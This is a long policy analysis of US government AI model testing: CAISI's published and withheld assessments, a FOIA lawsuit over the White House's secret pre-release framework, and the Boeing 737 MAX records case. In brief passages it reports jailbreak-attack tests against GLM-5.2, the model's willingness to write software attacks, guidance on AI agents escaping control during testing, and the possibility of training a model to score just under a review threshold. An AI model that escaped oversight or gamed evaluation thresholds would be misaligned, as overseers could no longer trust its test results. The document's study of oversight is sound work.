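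CAISI also explained how it weighted the tests. It counted five subjects equally, so the one abstract reasoning test in the results table mattered as much as the three mathematics tests combined. V4 Pro scored 46% on abstract reasoning, against 79% for GPT-5.5, but came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test. Critics who think the weighting unfair can calculate a different average from the published scores. They can also see that V4 Pro's hacking score was marked as an estimate from only some of the tasks.

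The May report also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result the commerce secretary would have had less reason to welcome. This is modest evidence of CAISI's independence, because it had told the public in September that DeepSeek was behind on cost and seven months later published contrary figures for a newer model.

### The American models

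Four days after the V4 Pro report, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Only a handful had led to full public reports on named models. Those reports covered only two American models, both of which CAISI had tested jointly with AISI in 2024.

Government policy partly explains the imbalance. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". American models appeared in the resulting reports mainly for comparison. The public could learn that GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek's models at hacking, but not what CAISI had found when it tested an American model before release, or whether the developer had fixed any faults.

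Companies sometimes describe government tests in the safety documents they publish with their models. *Transformer's Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, looked at OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. The documents don't explain the difference. CAISI may have found fewer faults, or it may have reported them in confidence and the companies left them out.

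### From April to November 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Some unnamed officials believed he lost the job because of his former employer, but that is less certain than the removal itself.

CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The announcement then disappeared from NIST's website. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that had linked to it, added an editor's note about the removal, and Transformer reported that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. The agreements were still public knowledge because newspapers had already covered them, but the removal took down the official count of CAISI's evaluations, one of the few things that let outsiders see how much of the testing was unpublished.

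The Wall Street Journal gave a reason for the removal in June, in a story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take the page down while they finished an executive order on testing advanced models. According to the story, after President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing internally.

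Only unnamed people described that instruction. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper on the record that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied that he had stopped the reports.

CAISI nevertheless published two assessments in July, both of Chinese models. The first was the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its cover is dated 8 July, although the text includes a company valuation from 17 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Either the June instruction did not cover Chinese models, or officials had relaxed it, or the newspaper's sources had described it too broadly.

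On 20 July, between the two reports, news broke that Chris Fall, Burns's successor, had resigned. The reason for his departure is not on the record. A congressional letter demanding an explanation says first that he resigned and later that the White House had reportedly ousted him.

In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to Reuters' summary of the report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run CAISI around the time Burns left, well before the reported order to stop publishing.

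The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff, said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It also stated flatly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong for the whole period since June. The centre published the two July assessments and, on 16 October, advice with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists ten practices for companies whose AI agents escape control during training or testing. One is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

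### What the July reports included

The GLM-5.2 report shows how much CAISI could still publish after the reported halt. CAISI judged that, at its release, the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a private software benchmark, CAISI found it significantly worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although its developer, Z.ai, had claimed that its coding ability was roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

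The report also found that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

That last comparison needs care, because CAISI tested the two groups differently. It reached the American models through the companies' online services, with the same safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so the tests didn't include any extra filters on the Chinese companies' services. CAISI disclosed this and warned that testing through those services might give different results. The choice is defensible, since an attacker can also download an open-weight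 model and avoid the company's filters. But a reader who saw only the headline figures might think CAISI had tested both groups through their companies' services.

The Kimi K3 assessment was shorter and covered only cyber-attacks. AISI and CAISI jointly found that the model trailed the American leaders. They reported that it completed their simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. It failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 attack-writing tests, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The testers warned that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

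Both July reports contained scores for American models, measured with some safeguards switched off. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the attack-writing benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. CAISI could evidently still publish sensitive information about American models when it needed a comparison for a Chinese one.

### Security or politics

A full test record could help an attacker, which is a reasonable argument for giving security officials control over what CAISI publishes. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has applied this argument to reports that were already public. It took them offline, and an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American vulnerabilities from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Moving CAISI closer to the president might also bring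 it more money and influence. It could use both, since its evaluations had little effect on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's newest models, according to Transformer.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear instead that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. But OpenAI, one of the companies that such a policy would supposedly protect, lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to receive more resources. Withholding reports on Chinese models would not obviously help American companies either. The motive might be more narrowly political. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On that account, publication suffered because CAISI lost a contest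 over who controls testing.

The choice of what to withhold is some evidence about the motive. A government worried about attackers should hide working methods and dangerous capabilities first. But the July reports included hacking scores and the finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to write attacks. They left out any measure of censorship, which would be of no use to an attacker. In December CAISI had published such a measure, reporting that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

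The missing censorship results are weak evidence against the security explanation, because the V4 Pro report of 1 May had none either, and it came out a month before the reported halt. The June instruction therefore cannot have started the omission. CAISI may have been short of staff, or may have decided that hacking mattered more. Congress had given it the same $10 million in each of three years, while the number and power of the models it had to test increased.

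The timing of the halt is harder to explain on security grounds. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the halt would last while the government carried out the executive order. By early August the White House had reportedly finished the testing framework the order required. If the halt had been a temporary precaution, CAISI should have resumed publishing fairly soon afterwards, or officials should have explained why it still could not. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had not resumed, though a slow start to the new framework could also explain the delay.

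None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. To establish that, an investigator would need CAISI's drafts, the final versions, and the messages asking for changes. The security explanation would look strong if officials removed attack techniques but left the conclusions alone, and weak if they softened a conclusion about a favoured company or held back a report that CAISI's own security reviewers had cleared. It would also help to know which finished reports were never published and who decided that. Outsiders can't answer these questions from the public record, because CAISI published so little about American models even before June that a change in how it treats them would be almost impossible to detect.

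### What Congress asked

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked the most direct questions. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had removed its testing agreements from view, why it had been blocked from publishing assessments, and why it had lost two directors. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and set a deadline of 1 September. Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had written about the administration's restrictions on access to advanced models.

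Khanna focused on China in his letter and did not ask how many reports on American models CAISI had finished but not published, or which released models it had tested. Lutnick could answer both questions without revealing test methods, and the answers would show whether the halt had affected American products.

Lutnick's department had a poor record of answering such letters. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, complained in October that the department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) adds that the department had not produced a single document. As members of the minority, Khanna and Lofgren could not issue subpoenas on their own. That may change, because Democrats won control of the House in November. Lofgren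 then announced that she would seek the committee chair, and on 12 November she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2026).

The bill to put CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, began in that committee, which approved it unanimously in June. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but the section establishing the centre would expire five years after enactment, according to PolicyRisk. Testing would remain voluntary. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

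Neither FedScoop's nor Transformer's account of the bill mentions a duty to publish evaluations, though the text may still contain one. Transformer expects the bill to let CAISI do roughly what it does now, with more stability and slightly more money. But unless the law specifies which results must be published and who may delay them, a White House official could still tell the centre to hold back a report, and the public might learn of it only from another anonymous source.

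## The lawsuit over the White House's unpublished testing framework

The executive order that reportedly led to the halt on CAISI's reports also created a new process for testing American models before release. The White House finished the rules for it around the start of August 2026, went through them with a few companies and declined to publish them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, has sued for them under the American Freedom of Information Act. The group wants to know how the process works, who gets early access to the models and what law allows it. It has not asked for test results.

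### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models cross it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that the order doesn't define the term any further.

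The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

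Section 3 also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models, so on paper a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might refuse, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. On that wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking ability would fall outside the process.

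Events in June made it harder to take the word "voluntary" at face value. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. It allowed only trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 at first, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Late that month OpenAI also agreed, without any public order, to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. All this happened outside the framework, which the departments were still writing, but the suspension gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

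### A finished document that stayed private

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web, which also reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, and reportedly told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

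White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day, and some of it leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. According to press reports summarised in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models (ones whose files the developer keeps private) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but not open models.

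That exclusion matters because both of CAISI's July assessments were of open-weight Chinese models. The government was therefore willing to publish tests of models outside the framework, while the most capable American models went through a process whose rules only a small group could read. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers feared that the process would entrench closed models with the government's approval.

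### From request to lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its request on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science and technology office, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), it asked for the complete text of the framework and any records identifying its legal authority or the companies that were or might be taking part. It asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under the same executive order. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

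An American agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a request, and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite an urgent one. On the tenth day the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply in that time. The science office said the request had come by the wrong route, so Protect Democracy resubmitted it on 25 August.

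Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. The ordinary deadline was still three days away for three of the four bodies, so the immediate dispute was over the failure to treat the request as urgent. To win an early order, the group had to persuade the court that the records would lose much of their value if they came late. It asked for them by 30 September, when legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on were due to expire unless Congress renewed them. It also argued that new models were coming out every few weeks, each probably after a review under rules the public could not examine.

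Several people who wanted to read the framework supported the motion with sworn statements, which the Protect Democracy memorandum quotes. Josh Becker, a California state senator who was considering a bill on AI standards, complained that his legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said that investors can put a price on burdensome rules as long as they know what the rules are. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a litigation software company, had lost access to Anthropic's two models on 12 June. He did not know whether his competitors were trusted partners, or how his own company could apply to become one.

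Protect Democracy chose these witnesses, and some of them have money at stake. The bureau cut off the models before the framework existed and used a different power, so reading the framework would not have warned Rothrock. That makes his loss of access weaker evidence. His complaint about competitors is more persuasive, because if the government helps decide which businesses get a new model first, the others have good reason to ask for the criteria.

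The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, they narrowed the request to four items: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE as given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. Protect Democracy had dropped its separate demand for lists of the AI companies taking part.

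### Thirty records, all withheld

The government answered by letter on 30 October. The four bodies had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information received a copy of the letter and reported the refusal.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record with a description and the legal ground for withholding it. Without one, a requester would have to argue about documents without knowing what they were. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court case. Bot Mutiny describes three kinds of record in the index that came with the letter.

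| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers certain internal deliberations and legal advice. The government claimed Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, for the messages because it had derived the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

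The earliest message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing organisations for early access before it had finished the rules for doing so. The last is dated 17 September, which suggests that the practice continued after the lawsuit began. The index named no partners, but in Pozen's terms it made a fairly deep secret shallower.

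The index also lists no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, perhaps because none exists or because the search missed it. The government cited only the draft executive order for the legal authority behind both programmes. That draft predates Trump's signature by nine days. The final order invokes the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, but doesn't name a statute that authorises the framework.

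Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### What the government would have to prove

In a separate records case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the usual approach to withheld records. The judge reviews the agency's decision afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify withholding the record. However, judges tend to give considerable weight to sworn statements about national security, and they can read a disputed document in private before deciding. The government claims three exemptions for the seven-page framework, and each requires different evidence.

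To withhold the framework under Exemption 1, the government would have to show that someone with the authority to classify it did so properly under the president's classification rules. In a 2025 case summarised by the Department of Justice, those were the rules in Executive Order 13526, which requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The October letter reportedly claims "grave damage to national security", which is close to the wording the rules reserve for top-secret material.

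This is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or may have meant that only some passages were classified. Someone may also have classified the document later. The rules allow that even after a records request has arrived, but only if the agency head, the deputy head or a designated senior official is involved. A court could clear up much of this by asking who classified the framework and when. It could also ask whether the company staff who discussed it on 4 August held security clearances, since people normally need one to receive classified material.

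The June order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but has no similar requirement for the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. This helps the plaintiff but does not settle the matter. If the framework repeats the secret threshold, for example, that passage could be properly classified even though the order does not require it.

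Under **Exemption 3**, the government must identify a statute that requires or allows it to withhold the information and show that the document falls within that statute. In the 2025 case, the arguments under Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The two exemptions raise different questions in this case because the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3.

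Congress passed that law so that companies could warn the government about cyber-attacks without exposing their own weaknesses. Its secrecy clause protects "cyber threat indicators" (such as the description of a software flaw) and "defensive measures" (such as a technique for blocking an attack) that have been shared with the federal government under the Act. A company's report that hackers are exploiting a flaw in its product would clearly qualify.

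A set of rules is a much less natural fit. Instructions for storing a model securely might count as a defensive measure, but the government would still have to show that someone had shared them with it under the Act. If its own officials wrote them, the information went from the government to others. Developers helped design the framework, so a few passages may have come from them, but probably not all seven pages.

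**Exemption 5** covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could also withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. The letter reportedly relies on the exemption's protections for internal deliberation, communications with the president and legal advice.

A document counts as deliberative only if it comes before a decision and forms part of the discussion about it. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not protect the policy an agency finally adopts, as distinct from the advice that led to it. The White House had announced that its framework was complete. It could reply that the document of 31 July was still under discussion, and Forlini (2026), reporting on the meeting of 4 August, wrote that it was unclear whether the framework was final. But the index covers records up to the middle of September, so it should list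 any later version that officials had adopted by then. If they had not adopted one, the August announcement was misleading.

The meetings with companies cause another difficulty, because the government can't easily call a document internal after giving it to outsiders. In a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged between a government department and an Indian tribe as internal, because the tribe was pursuing its own interests. AI developers are also pursuing their own interests when they negotiate over how the government will handle their products. Much would depend on whether the companies received the seven-page text or only heard a description of it.

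The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, but it applies mainly to the president and his close advisers. In 2013, a judge in the same Washington court refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on development aid that the government had circulated widely as policy. The ruling does not bind other judges, and a voluntary arrangement with companies is different from an order to officials. Still, the ruling is a useful precedent for Protect Democracy if the classification claim fails.

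Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. The draft came before the president's decision, and its description in the index mentions discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on its powers. The government may well be entitled to withhold the draft but have no good reason under Exemption 5 to withhold the finished framework.

### Releasing what is left

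Even when an exemption is valid, the law requires an agency to remove the exempt parts of a document and release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The October letter reportedly claims that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated this way.

This is believable for some of the messages about trusted partners. If an official takes the names out of a two-line email, little may be left except a greeting. It is harder to believe of a seven-page framework. Executive Order 13526 requires a classified document to indicate which portions are classified and which are not, so officials should already have done much of the sorting. They could black out a technical threshold or the location of a secure computer and still release the passages on who reviews a model, what the government may do with it and how a company applies to become a trusted partner.

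Since 2016, an agency withholding a record must also have good reason to expect that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless the law prohibits disclosure. This requirement adds little to a sound claim under Exemption 1, because classification already requires a showing of damage, or to a claim under Exemption 3 when the statute forbids release. It matters most for Exemption 5, where the usual argument for protecting deliberation is that officials will be less candid if they expect their advice to be published. To rely on that argument here, the government would have to explain whose candid advice a finished set of terms would expose.

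The government's Exemption 5 claim looks the weakest of the three, and its Exemption 1 claim looks the most likely to succeed, at least for some passages. The Exemption 3 claim depends on facts that only the government has. None obviously justifies withholding all seven pages of the framework, although a judge who reads it might find more sensitive detail than the press reports suggest.

### Can a voluntary rule be secret?

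The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework private. It plans to hold copies of, or have special access to, models that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. Publishing details of how it stores them would help those services, and a list of trusted partners would reveal other targets. The White House has argued that national-security tests could involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

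The official was also right that unclassified documents are not necessarily public. Many unclassified records, such as medical files, are exempt for other reasons, and no agency has to send every memo to the press. But once somebody makes a valid request, the government needs a legal ground for refusing. Not wanting to "broadcast" a document may be a fair answer to a journalist, but it is not one of the exemptions.

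Another argument for the government is that nobody has to follow these rules. Countries publish their laws because people can be punished for breaking them, whereas a company can decline to take part. Protect Democracy disagrees and calls the process a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Which side is closer to the truth depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the government showed with its June directive that it had other powers and was willing to use them. The framework's text might show whether refusal carries any penalty, such as losing government contracts.

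The rules also affect people who were not invited. Rothrock's company builds its product on other firms' models, and an open process would at least let it find out how to apply for early access. Protect Democracy also worries that political donations could influence which companies get favourable treatment, though it has not produced evidence that this happened under the framework. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the government's choices with its own rules, making it easier to expose favouritism or clear officials wrongly suspected of it.

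Withholding the exact threshold from the public does not stop a developer from training a model to score just below it and so avoid the review. Secrecy might prevent this if it also applied to developers, but they are the people most likely to learn the threshold, since the order allows the government to share its assessments with them "as appropriate".

### Secret rules and secret results

AISI and CAISI have mostly withheld results, whereas the White House's unpublished framework contains the rules for which models the government examines and for how long, who conducts the review, and who gets the model next. Often both the results and the rules are secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that neither the framework nor the government's evaluations were public, so people could not judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

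The reasons for keeping test results secret apply much less often to rules. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that the government may keep a model for 30 days. Rules also stay relevant longer than one model's score, because the same rule can apply to every later model.

Publishing the rules would help answer some of the four questions about a tester more than others. The public would learn a good deal about coverage, including which developers can submit models and what access they give. The rules might show who can change a finding, which is unclear now because the reported framework divides the review among several officials. They could also explain what the government does when it finds a serious fault, given that the order creates no power to block a release.

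Even if the court ordered the government to release all 60 pages, the public would learn very little about whether the tests are any good. The benchmarks are classified, and Protect Democracy has left them out of its request. The public also would not learn how well any model had scored.

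## Boeing 737 MAX test records and the outside review of the regulator

The government relied partly on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold its messages about trusted partners. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied the same exemption to let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold most of the documents behind its decision to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service after two crashes. But the public knows a great deal about what the FAA got wrong when it first approved the plane, because two outside groups read confidential records and published their conclusions.

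### Two crashes and a redesign

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made a stall more likely in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

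The FAA approved the first MAX in March 2017. Judge Tatel (2023) wrote in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* that Boeing had persuaded the agency that pilots of the previous model needed only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. Boeing assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only in one extreme manoeuvre. A Boeing employee then realised that it also activated at ordinary flying speeds, but the company did not correct its assurance, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out. Boeing admitted the deception in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors.

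On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), false sensor readings triggered MCAS on both flights and the pilots could not recover. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. Boeing changed the software, some hardware and the manuals. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a twenty-month review.

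During that review Flyers Rights, a passenger group, requested the documents the FAA was relying on. The agency found more than 100, released some and withheld or redacted most. The FAA (2022) did publish a summary of the known faults, including the reliance on one sensor. But Paul Hudson, the president of Flyers Rights, complained in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still could not judge the plane for themselves.

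### How the Supreme Court changed Exemption 4

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person (which includes a company). Most of the argument is about "confidential". According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, appeals courts for decades applied it to information whose release was likely either to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position or to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future.

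Argus Leader Media, a newspaper publisher, brought the case that ended this approach. It had asked the Department of Agriculture which shops took part in the food-stamp programme and how much each had redeemed. The lower courts ordered disclosure because it would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in June 2019. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

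The old test required a judge to predict what would happen if the government released a record, whereas under the new one the judge looks mainly at how the company has treated the information. A company that keeps nearly everything private therefore gets very broad protection, and an agency no longer has to prove that disclosure would reduce its supply of information to satisfy the exemption. The 2016 requirement that agencies foresee some harm from disclosure may bring back part of the old test, but the appeals court did not discuss that requirement in the Flyers Rights case.

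The trial judge also ruled that the importance of the MAX records to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Britain's exemption for commercial interests, by contrast, requires officials to weigh the public interest, and 346 deaths would surely count heavily in favour of release.

### Why Flyers Rights lost

Flyers Rights conceded that Boeing customarily kept this kind of information private, but argued that the company had lost any right to confidentiality because officials had promised to be open. The FAA agreed that if the government explicitly says it will disclose information and a company then hands it over, the company can't call it confidential. The two sides disagreed about whether the government had made such a statement.

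The group cited four statements by the FAA and two by Boeing. The head of the FAA had told Congress that transparency was one of the keys to restoring public trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel, writing for all three judges, found these statements far too general to commit the FAA to releasing the disputed documents. The agency also had a standing policy against releasing a company's proprietary data without that company's written permission.

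Under this part of the ruling, a minister's promise of openness about AI testing would give a later requester almost nothing to rely on. A clause in the testing agreement stating that the evaluator will publish a model's scores 30 days after launch would be much closer to the explicit statement that Flyers Rights needed, and could therefore also help an outsider in court. But the judges used a standard that both sides had accepted, so another agency could still contest that standard.

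Four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments on Boeing's work. Flyers Rights argued that Exemption 4 could not cover these comments because it covers only information obtained from outside the government. The court replied that releasing them would reveal information Boeing had supplied. It added that an agency can often release at least part of its analysis without revealing the underlying data, and must explain why when it can't. The FAA had released two of the four documents in redacted form.

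An AI test score is further removed from company data than a comment on a Boeing design is, because the evaluator produces the score. A developer might still object that the score reveals what its model can do, but that objection would be hard to defend once customers can measure the model's abilities themselves.

Flyers Rights also invoked the rule that agencies may not operate under secret law. The group claimed that the methods Boeing had devised to show that the MAX met the regulations had become part of the FAA's law. The court disagreed because nothing obliged the agency to let anyone use the methods for another aircraft. On this reasoning, the White House's testing framework looks more like law than Boeing's methods do, since it is meant for every developer that takes part. But no court had yet used the rule to limit Exemption 4, and the government is defending the framework under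 other exemptions.

The last argument was that the FAA could have separated out more material and released it. Courts presume that an agency has done this properly unless the requester offers evidence to the contrary, which is hard to find without seeing the documents. The FAA had also given detailed reasons, saying that further editing would release only meaningless fragments. Boeing claimed that even the tables of contents would give competitors a roadmap to its methods. The agency had released some material over Boeing's objections.

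### Would disclosure dry up cooperation?

The second half of the old Exemption 4 test was a legal version of a fear that AI evaluators also have, that companies will supply less information if the government publishes it. How seriously to take that fear depends on what a company loses by refusing.

Boeing could not sell the MAX to airlines without the FAA's approval, so it had to submit data however much it disliked the idea of publication. The grocers in the Supreme Court case were in a similar position. FMI, the trade association that won the case, described the information in *Supreme Court Remands and Reverses Decision Against Food Marketing Institute* as something businesses were required to give the government. Disclosure would not have stopped businesses from supplying the information in either case. It might have helped competitors, but an agency can often meet that separate objection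 by removing the design details.

A better argument for secrecy is that the law can force a company to submit documents but not to be frank in them. Engineers who expect rivals and lawyers to read their reports may write less down. The MAX gives this argument little support, because Boeing misled the FAA even though agency policy had promised since at least 2007 to protect manufacturers' proprietary data. Boeing wanted to keep the plane's price competitive by sparing airlines expensive pilot training, and confidentiality did not remove that motive. The case shows that a promise of secrecy is not enough to make a company candid, though one case can't establish how frank other manufacturers are.

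AI developers can refuse the tests, at least in law, so the fear is more realistic for AISI and CAISI. But the tests also help companies find faults they can fix and give them results to cite when customers or legislators ask about safety.

So far, there is little evidence that publication drives companies away. AISI published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and both companies kept supplying new ones. When Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI, press reports pointed to a White House request rather than an unwelcome finding. This evidence is limited, because AISI may have published only what the companies could tolerate. We will learn more by seeing whether OpenAI keeps supplying its models after AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra. Until then, a government that argues publication will drive companies away could at least say whether any company has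 threatened to withdraw, without naming it.

Making the tests compulsory would deal with refusals, but legislators would still need a way to catch a developer that submitted incomplete or misleading information. The FAA had compulsory powers but still missed what Boeing left out. Outsiders later found much of it by going through the files.

### The engineers who read the files

In 2019 the FAA set up a team called the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. The chair was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The other 28 members came from the FAA, the space agency NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on approving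 the MAX. The foreign members had good reason to be critical, since their citizens fly on planes the FAA certifies.

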